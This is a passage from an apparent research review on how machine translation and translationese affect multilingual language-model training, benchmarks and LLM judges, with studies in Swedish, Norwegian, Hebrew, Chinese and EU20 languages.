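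As in the Chinese round-trip results, changing the content raised multiple-choice scores more than repairing the language did. The gain over plain translation was also larger on questions that depend on culture (about 7 points) than on others (about 2), which fits the knowledge explanation. But cultural adaptation also raised maths scores by almost 10 points, to 66.0%. Local knowledge can hardly explain that, so the rewriting probably improved the prompts in other ways too. The open-ended results are also limited, because the test prompts were translations and Mora and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may favour translationese.

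Sant and colleagues found that translation itself did much more damage. They tuned four small models, which could already follow instructions, on Alpaca in 50 European languages and regional varieties. They measured whether the models followed instructions that software can check, such as a required number of words. Average accuracy across all models and languages fell from 30.9% before this training to 21.7% after training on examples that NLLB had translated in full. It was 31.2% when they left code and labels unchanged and had Gemma 4 rebuild the tasks that translation would break. A final round of corrections by Gemma 4 raised it to 34.9%, and this version beat direct translation in all 200 combinations of model and language.

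Part of the improvement may come from Gemma 4's own writing, since it is much stronger than the models they trained. Even so, a 9-point drop is hard to explain if translation artifacts matter little. The experiments use different translators, languages and data, and they also test different abilities. A mistranslated word limit can teach a model to ignore word limits without affecting how it answers history questions.

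The direct translations also raised the models' average similarity to reference answers on Aya's evaluation prompts, most of which are translations from English. That test alone would have made the training look successful. Models trained on Bactrian-X followed instructions better than those trained on the final EuroAlpaca data in the 20 languages the datasets share (40.1% against 38.5%). Sant and colleagues suggest this may be because Bactrian-X's responses were written directly in the target language.

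The Hebrew experiment shows how much current models' results on translated and native tests can differ. Keinan and Tsarfaty built native inference tests from existing Hebrew questions, summaries and paraphrases, and tuned six generative models on 15,000 sentence pairs from a machine translation of MultiNLI. On translated pairs from the same collection, scores rose by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the native tests, the three models with the lowest initial scores gained 0.01 to 0.19, while the three strongest, two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen3.6, lost 0.26 to 0.29.

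These losses are larger than any on the native tests of 2024, but translation may not be the main cause. After training, the strongest models labelled 59 to 75% of the neutral pairs as contradictions, compared with 2 to 3% before. In the native tests, the two sentences of a neutral pair come from different documents, whereas MultiNLI's crowdworkers wrote the second sentence to fit the first. A model could therefore learn the wrong boundary between neutral and contradiction from MultiNLI even if the Hebrew were perfect. Training on a round-trip translation of the native pairs would help separate the two explanations, but Keinan and Tsarfaty did not do this.

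For languages with very little native data, developers still have to use translations. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combines instructions machine-translated with Google Translate with native and bilingual material, after two native speakers had rated a sample of 50 translated sentences. Aya's few thousand Wolof instructions could have increased the native share of the training data, but the developers kept them for testing because so few public Wolof benchmarks exist.

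## Models that prefer literal phrasing

Training on translations may also teach a model to prefer literal phrasing. For "Let's go", Swedish speakers usually say *Nu går vi* ("now we go"). The word-for-word version, *Låt oss gå*, is grammatical but less natural. Kunz found that training on translated English makes models worse at predicting native English, but this result doesn't show which phrasings the models have picked up.

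Researchers can test this with minimal pairs, two versions of a sentence that differ as little as possible, as in the grammar tests used on the pretrained models. Here one version is literal and the other is idiomatic, meaning it is what a native speaker would say. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's preference.

Asking the model directly would be simpler but less reliable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could know a language's grammar without ever having seen the word "grammatical", and would then answer questions about grammaticality badly.

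### A Swedish dataset from subtitles

In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) built 600 such pairs from English subtitles, which are mostly spoken dialogue. They translated the subtitles with OPUS-MT, a small translation system. A native Swedish speaker picked out translations that showed signs of translationese and wrote a more idiomatic version of each. The dataset also includes GPT-5's translations, which a second native speaker compared with the human ones.

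Each flawed translation has up to three tags. Some tags mark clear errors, such as bad grammar, missing words or lost meaning. Others mark a subtle shift in meaning or tone, or a word that a fluent speaker would not choose. A third group gives the likely cause, such as slang, an idiom or word-for-word translation.

| English | OPUS-MT | Problem | More idiomatic Swedish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
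| This dope watch | *Den här knarkklockan* | Means "this drug watch" | *Den här fräna klockan* |
| Poor little thing | *Stackars lilla sak* | *Sak* is a thing, never a person | *Din stackare* |
| It's got good bones (of a house) | *Den har bra ben* | The idiom is lost | *Den har bra stomme* |

Literal translation can also get the tone wrong. "Get well soon", translated word for word, sounds like a command in Swedish. GPT-5 made fewer errors of every kind, and the annotator judged about 40% of its translations to be as good as the human version and another 6% to be better.

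Kunz and colleagues tested 16 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how often the human version was more probable, averaged over all 16 models.

| Text given to the model | Human version against OPUS-MT | Human version against GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish sentence only | 51.2% | 43.8% |
| Request to translate, with the English sentence | 39.3% | 30.7% |
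| The same, with ten preceding English sentences | 43.5% | 32.8% |

Without the English, the models chose the OPUS-MT version about 49% of the time. Most had little preference either way, although Kunz and colleagues describe all of them as biased towards machine translation. Seven of the 16 chose the human version more often than not, and the best did so in 58.3% of pairs. A lack of preference is still a poor result, because the annotator had selected these sentences for their flawed translations.

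When the models could see the English, they chose the OPUS-MT translation more often, in about 61% of cases. The increase was especially large for translations tagged as word-for-word. The best model in each of three families preferred these in 37 to 45% of cases without the English, and in 54 to 71% with the English and ten preceding sentences. The models may have chosen them partly for their faithfulness, since the prompt asks for a translation and the human versions are sometimes quite free.

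The comparison with GPT-5 provides less evidence about literal phrasing because so many of GPT-5's translations were good. Larger models tended to choose GPT-5's version more often when they were given the English text, perhaps because they are better at recognising a good translation.

### Whether probability is a fair measure

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so sentence length can affect the comparison. For example, a literal sentence might have six tokens and a total log probability of −12, while its idiomatic counterpart has four tokens and a total of −10. The idiomatic sentence is more probable as a whole, but its perplexity is higher, at e^2.5 (about 12.2) against e^2 (about 7.4). The method would therefore record a preference for the literal sentence. Longer sentences often contain more words and word endings that are easy to predict, which lowers their perplexity.

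In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026), most of one model's apparent preference for literal Swedish came from sentence length. Kunz took 967 pairs of literal and idiomatic phrasings from a popular book about English-influenced Swedish. The literal versions averaged 5.09 words and the idiomatic ones 4.41. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text, preferred the idiomatic version in only 48.9% of all pairs, but in 73.0% of pairs with equal numbers of tokens. The figure rose to 82.1% when Kunz also removed pairs in which the idiomatic version was not clearly better, though this left only 134 pairs.

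Length is a less likely explanation for the subtitle results, because there the human versions are slightly longer on average than the OPUS-MT ones.

Differences in meaning can also distort the comparison. Hu and colleagues show that the probability of a sentence depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing two sentences is therefore informative only if they convey nearly the same message. Some of the Swedish pairs differ more than that. One pair consists of a literal "let us take a look" and *Kom så kollar vi*, roughly "come on, we'll check".

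Even when both versions mean the same thing, the idiomatic one may be more typical of speech than of writing. Kunz suspects that this is one reason models learn idiomatic language slowly. A model trained mostly on written Swedish could then give a colloquial phrase a low probability even if it had never seen translated text. The share of literal choices is therefore only a rough measure of how natural a model's Swedish is. Changes in one model's choices are more informative because the sentence pairs stay the same.

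### Preferences before and after instruction tuning

Kunz measured such changes during training. Besides the pairs from the book, the tests included 479 Swedish idioms, each paired with a version that replaced one word with a plausible substitute. Swedes compare "apples and pears", for example, so the altered version replaces "pears" with "oranges", as in English. Other pairs contrasted correct sentences with learners' mistakes, or with versions in which two words were swapped or one was missing.

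Idiomatic preferences developed later than grammar. Llama 3 had more than 95% of its final accuracy on the grammar tests before AI Sweden's additional training. It needed 3,900 steps of that training to reach the same level on idioms, and 5,325 steps to reach it on the length-matched literal pairs.

Instruction tuning on translated data then undid much of this. The table shows accuracy for AI Sweden's model and for a 135-million-parameter English model that Kunz had further trained on Swedish.

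| Test | 135M, before | 135M, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idiomatic against literal, equal length | 69.4% | 50.0% | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Idioms | 81.8% | 68.4% | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Learners' word-choice errors | 85.6% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Swapped or missing words | 95.8% | 93.9% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The smaller model ended up scoring at chance on literal phrasing, although its grammar barely declined. Kunz had prompted Gemma, which translated the instruction data, to write natural and idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 translated conversations found little obvious translationese. Most of the drop in the model's literal-phrasing score came early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it.

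But the experiment does not include a model tuned on native Swedish instructions, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to translation. Instruction data also tends to be formal and technical, which could make colloquial phrasing less probable in any language. Results from Kunz and colleagues suggest that this style has an effect. On the same length-matched pairs, Google's instruction-tuned versions of four Gemma 3 models scored 7 to 12 points below the base models, though Google has not published the tuning data, which may include translations too. The tuned version of the original Llama 3 scored 2 points above its base model. AI Sweden's model lost more, 22 points, so translated data probably did some additional harm.

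The size of the loss also depends on the test. On the subtitle pairs, without the English, AI Sweden's model lost only about 4 points after tuning, and the largest Gemma model gained 3.

### Native speakers' judgements of Norwegian answers

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested the text models write rather than the probabilities they assign, by asking five native Norwegian speakers to compare complete answers. The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of Norwegian text and tuned it in two ways. One version learned to reproduce answers that Tower+ had translated from English into Norwegian. The other never saw a translated answer. After brief tuning on 1,000 English examples, it was trained on-policy, meaning that it wrote its own Norwegian answers, an LLM judge graded them, and training made the better-graded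 ones more likely.

The native speakers compared answers to 100 prompts and were told to judge only fluency. The on-policy model won 67.5% of comparisons with the model tuned on translations, counting a tie as half a win. The difference in most individual answers was small. The two were equally fluent in about a third of the comparisons, and the model tuned on translations showed only occasional traces of English. The annotators' guidelines list examples to look for, such as *jeg vil se deg neste gang*, a literal "I will see you next time", where a Norwegian would write *sees neste gang*.

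The two training methods differ in more than their use of translations, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that translation was the cause. Other experiments by Samuel and colleagues support that explanation. When they changed only the translator, from Tower+ to a small OPUS model, an automatic fluency score fell from 85.7 to 68.2. In the on-policy method, translating the initial 1,000 English examples into Norwegian lowered the final score from 94.2 to 91.0. The scorer was trained partly on round-trip translations labelled as less fluent, so it may be especially sensitive to translationese, but it agreed with the native speakers in 85.5% of the cases where they had a clear preference.

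On-policy training seems a promising alternative for languages with enough native text to train a fluent base model. It would help less where pretraining also depends on translations.

### Literal translations and the data behind them

Developers increasingly use general language models as translators, so literal phrasing in the models' output can become training data for other models. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common such phrasing is. They had five models, two of them with extra prompts, translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, which produced 2,700 translations. Three expert translators marked every phrase or sentence structure that followed the source too literally.

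Li and colleagues counted a translation as having significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones exceeded this threshold. For Chinese, the share ranged from 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76% for Mistral-7B, a general model.

Asking for a natural style in the translation prompt did not reliably help, and in one case it raised GPT-4's share from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 to polish its finished translations worked better, reducing the share from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

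Li and colleagues suspected that models learn this habit from the example translations used to tune them. In a sample from ALMA's training data, 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs had significant translationese. These pairs came from standard translation benchmarks, whose reference translations were mostly written by people, so models can learn literal phrasing from human translators as well as from machines. But ALMA-13B, which trained on this data, had the lowest share of translationese for Chinese, so the presence of such examples doesn't explain the differences between models.

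Changing the training examples provides better evidence. The researchers tuned two models on three versions of about 31,600 sentence pairs: one with the original references, one with new translations by GPT-4, and one with references that GPT-4 had polished. The translators then ranked the output of the tuned Llama 3.1 models from 1 (best) to 3.

| Training references | English to Chinese | German to English |
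| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New GPT-4 translations | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing helped more than retranslating, which suggests the gain did not come only from copying a stronger model. One German sentence uses a verb that can also mean "wait" to say that some amplifiers offer impressive authenticity. The model trained on the original references wrote that they "wait with an authenticity". After training on polished references, it wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity". Estimated translation quality also rose slightly, so the more natural wording did not seem to reduce accuracy.

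Filtering takes less work than polishing, since it only removes the references with the highest perplexity. Removing 20% of references improved both naturalness and estimated quality, and naturalness kept improving up to 40%. However, Li and colleagues used perplexity both to choose which references to remove and to measure naturalness, so the naturalness result is partly circular. Human rankings confirmed the benefit of polishing but did not cover filtering.

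In smaller languages such as Swedish, a perplexity filter might also discard idiomatic sentences and keep literal ones. In the Chinese and English documents, translations with more literal passages tended to have higher perplexity, but in many of the Swedish pairs, the literal version had the lower perplexity. The filter relies on a model that already predicts natural phrasing well.

### Larger models

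Larger models seem to do better on obvious cases. On the subtitle pairs without the English, the base Gemma model with 270 million parameters chose the human version over OPUS-MT's in 47.3% of cases, and the one with 12 billion did so in 55.3%. The method requires the probability of every token in a given sentence. Companies often don't provide these probabilities for their largest models, so researchers usually have to examine those models' writing instead.

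In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether text written by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B resembles translation. They gave each model the first sentences of European Parliament speeches and had it continue each one in the same language. A classifier trained on human originals and human translations labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although the models had written them directly in German. For Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

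Some of this may reflect machine writing in general, because the classifier also flagged some English passages. With a stricter dataset of confirmed native speakers, the classifier flagged almost no English, while the German figures were 18 to 26 points higher.

A native speaker who judged single German sentences detected less than the classifier and flagged none of Gemini's, though the sample contained only a handful from each model. The classifier processed passages of about 2,000 tokens and could detect small differences in the frequency of common words. Native German speeches use *auch* ("also") more often than translated ones, and the models used it at a rate closer to that of the translations. But the models rarely used *äußerst* ("extremely"), a less common word that is more typical of translated German.

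It is unclear whether the models learned these patterns from translated training data or whether they process text internally in a way that resembles English, whatever language they write in. The classifier flagged less text in Greek and Pashto, and Valentini and colleagues suggest this may be because models saw fewer translations in those languages. But Thompson and colleagues found the most heavily translated web text in the smallest languages, which suggests the opposite. Testing models whose training data is fully documented could help distinguish the two explanations.

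## Translated prompts and automatic judges

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request such as "write a speech for my sister's wedding" has no single correct answer, so developers usually use an LLM judge to compare two models' answers. The judge reads the prompt and both answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers then compute the win-rate difference, which is the share of comparisons a model wins minus the share it loses. A model that wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 32 and ties 18 has a win-rate difference of 0.18.

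Translation can affect this result through both the prompt and the judge. One model may handle a translated prompt better than the other. The judge may also favour answers that read like translations, or score answers less reliably in some languages. In Chen and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiment, for example, the gap between native and translated data depended heavily on which judge scored the answers.

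### Round-trip prompts and win rates

Most open-ended tests outside English use machine-translated prompts. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) lists seven public multilingual benchmarks for open-ended writing, and six of them use machine translation, sometimes with human corrections. The exception is a set of 250 native prompts per language from the Aya project.

Kreutzer and colleagues tested how much translating prompts changes a comparison between two models, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They took the Aya prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish and used four systems to translate each prompt into English and back, or into Portuguese and back if the prompt was in English. Both models answered the original and the round-trip prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They instructed GPT-4o to choose the answer that was in the right language, completed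 the request, and was correct and fluent. They also randomised the order of the two answers, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

The table shows averages over the five languages. ChrF measures how many short sequences of characters the returned prompt shares with the original. A positive win-rate difference means that Aya Expanse 8B won more often.

| Translator | ChrF | xCOMET | Win-rate difference | Change |
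| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original prompts) | | | 0.18 | |
| Google Translate | 69.2 | 93.7 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| Command A | 66.3 | 92.8 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| NLLB | 59.0 | 90.0 | 0.26 | +0.08 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 54.6 | 90.6 | 0.32 | +0.14 |

All four translators moved the average towards Aya Expanse 8B, but it rose from 0.18 to 0.32 only when Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model in the same family, translated the prompts. For NLLB, Kreutzer and colleagues report a change of 0.06 in their summary, but their results for the individual languages average 0.08, the figure shown here.

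A developer could not have predicted these changes from xCOMET, which rates Aya's translations slightly above NLLB's. On the English prompts, Aya and Google have almost the same xCOMET score (96.55 and 96.54), yet Aya's round trip changed the win-rate difference by 0.14 and Google's by 0.03. ChrF ranks the four systems in the same order as their effects, but with so few systems this may be a coincidence.

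The averages also hide large differences between languages.

| Prompt language | Original | Google | Command A | NLLB | Aya 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Portuguese | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

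Google's average change is small partly because a fall of 0.13 in Arabic cancels a rise of 0.13 in Turkish. In Chinese, Gemma had a lead on the original prompts that was not statistically significant, but Aya Expanse 8B had a significant lead on the prompts translated by NLLB or Aya. Chinese accounts for much of the overall effect. Without it, the average change is less than 0.02 for NLLB and 0.08 for Aya.

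Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse 8B gains because its training made it familiar with translated prompts. This is plausible and would explain why the largest gain came with a translator from the same family. But they did not test it, and Command A, also from Cohere, had a much smaller effect.

A simpler explanation is that bad translations harm Gemma more. For both models, the better a round-trip translation preserved a prompt, the closer the model's answer was to its answer to the original. This correlation was slightly stronger for Gemma than for Aya Expanse 8B with all four translators. Some of the translations were bad. NLLB left placeholders where it had no suitable token, and Aya often answered a prompt instead of translating it until the researchers told it to return only the translation. Researchers could separate the explanations by having a large Gemma model translate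 the prompts. If familiarity matters, Gemma 2 9B should then gain.

Translating native prompts into English, the language most models know best, is also risky. In *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages, a model answered 36.40% of the questions correctly in English translation, 8.08% lower than its accuracy on the native originals. The paper suggests that translation may lose some of the cultural context.

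### Recommendations for test prompts

Kreutzer and colleagues give developers a checklist, which covers whether people have written, edited or localised the prompts and whether the prompts represent every language in the test. Developers who use translations should measure and report the translation quality of those particular prompts and try to improve it. The checklist also includes reporting results and significance tests separately for each language, which would have revealed the problem in Chinese.

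Publishing the exact settings is also useful, since they can affect results more than translation does. In a separate comparison of Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Kreutzer and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. On Japanese prompts, Qwen won by 0.10 at temperature 0, but Aya Expanse won by 0.43 at temperature 1. The translation experiment also used temperature 1, so its win rates might differ at the lower temperatures that developers often choose.

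### Human text against back-translated text

An LLM judge can also introduce its own bias, even when the prompts are native. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by having judges choose between two versions of the same text. They used Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark in 122 language variants, and selected ten languages with many digital resources (such as Arabic), ten with a moderate amount (such as Greek) and ten with few (such as Zulu).

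The comparison used 200 items per language. Each item had two versions, the human text and a copy that NLLB had translated into another language and back. The two versions could differ in length by at most 5%, so that the judge could not simply choose the longer one.

The judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Let yᵢ be 1 if it chose the machine version of pair i the first time and 0 if it chose the human version, and let y′ᵢ be its choice the second time. Zhang and colleagues define bias severity as

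S = (number of pairs with yᵢ = 1 and y′ᵢ = 1) / (number of pairs with yᵢ = y′ᵢ).

Suppose a judge makes the same choice in both orders for 160 of 200 pairs, and chooses the machine version in 40 of those 160. Its bias severity is 40/160, or 0.25. The remaining 40 pairs don't count, because the judge's choice changed with the order. A judge that always chose the human version would score 0, and one with no preference would score about 0.5.

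GPT-4o showed little bias in the high-resource languages and much more in the low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues give exact averages for a variant of the test in which they also planted an error in the machine version, such as a wrong answer in the answer key. The next table shows those averages for a judge from the Qwen3 family, before and after two kinds of further training, along with results from a second test that used answers from the Aya dataset.

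| Test | Judge | High-resource | Medium | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belebele | Original | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Belebele | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Belebele | Proposed correction | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| Aya answers | Original | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| Aya answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.103 | 0.138 | 0.266 |
| Aya answers | Proposed correction | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.164 |

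The original judge chose the human version in at least 87% of its consistent decisions on Belebele, so these numbers don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the bias as systematically favouring machine-translated text. The judge still made mistakes, since a version with a planted error should always lose. The mistakes were most frequent in Yoruba, where the original judge chose the faulty version of the Aya answers in 47% of its consistent decisions, which is close to guessing.

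It is less clear how much of this comes from a bias toward translationese. A judge that understands little Yoruba may miss the planted error whether a human or a machine produced the sentence around it. Putting the same errors into the human versions would help separate the two problems. In the Chinese example that Zhang and colleagues give for the Aya test, the faulty answer matches the human wording exactly until the planted error. If many items are like this, the test mostly measures whether the judge detects errors.

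The human versions in Belebele are also translations, except for the English texts. So the experiment can show that a judge sometimes accepts machine-translated wording over a human translation, but not how the judge would treat text originally written by a native speaker.

### Resemblance to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues looked for properties of the texts that were associated with the judge's choices. The first was the similarity between the model's internal representation of a text and its average representation of English text, measured at each layer and then averaged. The machine version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version was.

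However, a later analysis in the same work reports the opposite direction for what it calls the same measure but describes differently, so this result is hard to rely on.

The second property was how well a model could predict the text given its English translation. Zhang and colleagues computed each version's surprisal, the logarithm of its perplexity given the English, and divided the machine version's surprisal by the human version's. A ratio below 1 means the machine version was easier to predict. The ratio tended to be lower in pairs where the judge chose the machine version.

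This agrees with what Kunz and colleagues found in Swedish, where models gave literal translations a higher probability when the English was included in their input. But a correlation doesn't establish why a judge chose a text. Clear, well-formed text is often predictable too, and some predictable machine versions may have been good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data, because its contents are largely unknown.

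### A judge trained to separate translation artifacts

Their proposed correction, DIBJudge, trains the judge to keep these two properties out of its decisions. It splits the model's representation of a text into two parts, one for judging quality and one for storing resemblance to English and predictability. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

L = L_task + β · L_compress + γ · L_bias + λ · L_disc.

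L_task is high when the judge makes wrong decisions from the first part. L_compress limits how much information that part can hold, which encourages the model to drop unneeded details. L_bias is high when the second part fails to capture the two unwanted properties, and L_disc is high when the two parts are statistically related. The weights β, γ and λ balance these aims. After training, the judge uses only the first part.

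Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues similarly removed translationese from sentence embeddings, but here the model learns the separation during training. The correction did not make the judge worse overall. On M-RewardBench, which tests in 23 languages whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the corrected 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the original and 88.6% for a version that other researchers had trained on the same data without the correction.

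On Belebele, the correction reduced the original judge's bias severity by about 85% in high-resource languages but by only 23% in low-resource ones, where the bias was greatest. It may also work less well on translation systems other than NLLB, which produced the machine translations in the tests and in part of the training data. Yemanberhan and colleagues found that detectors of machine-translated text can learn to recognise particular systems, and a judge might do the same. Zhang and colleagues report similar results with other translators for the training data, but a test on answers from a translator not used in training would be more informative.

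### Translated instructions for the judge

Developers can also translate the judge's instructions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models score texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so a good judge should have given them high scores in every language. One of the nine kinds of prompt had the instructions and scoring rules translated into the language of the text.

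The same translation strategy helped Gemma 3, raising the average score it gave by 0.83 points, but harmed Aya Expanse 32B, lowering its average by 0.32, although the texts were identical. The largest drop for a single language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Gemma's average rose partly because it started unusually low. With plain English instructions, it gave the reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29, but with other kinds of prompt, its scores returned to the range of the other judges.

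The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 1.2% for the choice of prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues recommend that developers check a prompt with the specific judge, task and languages they plan to use. A single judge with a single prompt is therefore a weak basis for comparing languages, even if none of the answers are translated.

### A model's own translations as a defence

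Models trained on translations may have an advantage on translated tests, and an LLM judge could increase it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, argue that developers can largely avoid this by having the model translate its own answers. They reason that a model's own translations differ from the machine translations in the benchmarks, and that language models translate so fluently that little translationese remains.

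Their training method depends on such translations. Llama 3 8B answers a request in English and, separately, in another language such as German, then translates its English answer into German. Because the model is better at English, they assume that the translated answer is better than the one written directly in German, and train the model to make the translated answer more probable. For English requests, they favor the original English answer over one translated from another language. The improved model then produces new pairs of answers for a second round of training.

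GPT-4 scored samples of both kinds of answer from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Russian | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written directly | 8.34 | 6.43 | 6.66 | 4.69 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
| Translated from the model's English answer | 9.32 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 7.89 |

Much of the gap arose because Llama 3 8B often answered Russian and Japanese requests in the wrong language, and translating the English answer fixed that. In English, GPT-4 preferred the untranslated answer in 72% of pairs, so it seems to have favored the answer that was originally better, at least when the difference was large, rather than translations in general. In Spanish, which Llama already wrote fairly well, GPT-4 chose the translated answer in only 57% of pairs, and a slight preference for translationese could account for some of that.

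The reasons Yang and colleagues give for trusting self-translation are weaker than their results. Google Translate produced both their training prompts and the Spanish version of one of their tests, so training and testing were not entirely separate. Fluent translations can also be too literal. Li and colleagues found significant translationese in about half of the language-model translations they examined, and Yang and colleagues concede elsewhere that artifacts may remain.

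Kreutzer and colleagues found that the translator that shifted their comparison most was a language model from the same family as one of the competing models, and the shift favoured that competitor. They translated prompts, not training answers, so this doesn't directly refute Yang and colleagues. But it suggests that a model's own translations could be a particularly poor choice for testing that model.

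The training method appears to work. After two rounds, accuracy on MGSM, the human-translated maths test, rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across the five training languages, and in Spanish from 45.6% to 64.0%. The problems have fixed answers, so these scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. On open-ended prompts, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 14.7% to 22.2%, and in English from 24.9% to 34.1%. A preference for translated answers can't easily explain the English gain, because the English training favoured untranslated answers. The size of the gains in the other languages is less certain because it depends on GPT-4 as the judge.

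### Social bias in translated questions

Researchers also use translated prompts to study how models behave, and a translation artifact can then look like a trait of the model. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 stereotypes people more in some languages than in others. They used DeepL, a commercial translation service, to translate English tests of social bias into Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. One test was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, from which they took 100 questions each on age, gender, nationality, race and religion.

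Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. Others contain the answer. For the second kind, the bias score is

s = 2 · (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1,

which runs from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it). For questions with too little information, the score is (1 − accuracy) · s.

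Liang and Mahmoud conclude that GPT-4 is more biased in Arabic and Spanish than in Chinese and English. For example, the score on gender questions that contained the answer was 0.60 in Arabic and 0.53 in English.

A poor translation could produce a difference like this by itself. Suppose s is 0.5 in both languages, and GPT-4 answers 90% of the unanswerable questions correctly in English but 80% in Arabic because some Arabic questions are confusing. Its bias score would double from 0.05 in English to 0.10 in Arabic, although it is no more inclined towards the stereotype in Arabic.

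Grammar could also affect the second test, in which GPT-4 matched words with social groups. In English, "engineer" can refer to a man or a woman, but a translator into Spanish has to choose a form and will often choose the masculine *ingeniero*. If GPT-4 then pairs the word with a man's name, it may be following the grammar. This example is invented, and the effect is unproven. GPT-4's gender score on this test was in fact very low (below 0.1) in French, which also has grammatical gender.

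Liang and Mahmoud list translation artifacts among their limitations. One way to estimate the effect would be to translate the English questions into Arabic and back and give them to GPT-4 again. If the bias score rose, translation would explain at least part of the difference between the languages.

Other researchers do check their translations, with varying success. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate 1,200 English prompts into six languages. It then had GPT-4o translate a sample back into English and used embeddings to compare the meaning with the original. This should catch large changes in meaning, but it can miss a wrong word that translates back to the original English word, as *Scheck* does.

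Translation can also affect what people write. *RealityTest* (2026) used machine-translated survey scenarios to study how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. A French-speaking member of the team noticed that early translations had lost the conversational tone, so the team told the translation model to write what a native speaker would say. The team found no sign that participants had misunderstood the task, but warns that the Chinese and Hindi responses may partly reflect translation artifacts.

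## Translation errors in the EU20 benchmarks

A mistranslated word can make the keyed answer incorrect in a test with a fixed answer key, while in an open-ended prompt it may change the response only slightly. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 European languages.

*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) introduced EU20, which was built with DeepL. Besides MMLU, it includes ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (maths word problems), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, one of the best of the 40 models tested, averaged 79% in English, 75% in Swedish and 66% in Latvian. The scores alone can't show how much of the 13-point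 gap between English and Latvian comes from the model's weaker Latvian and how much from mistranslated questions.

To check whether the translated tests are useful, the team compared 17 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.72 in English and ranged from 0.57 in Czech to 0.90 in Polish. This supports using EU20 to rank models within a language, but it doesn't show that scores are comparable between languages, because errors that lowered every model's score equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

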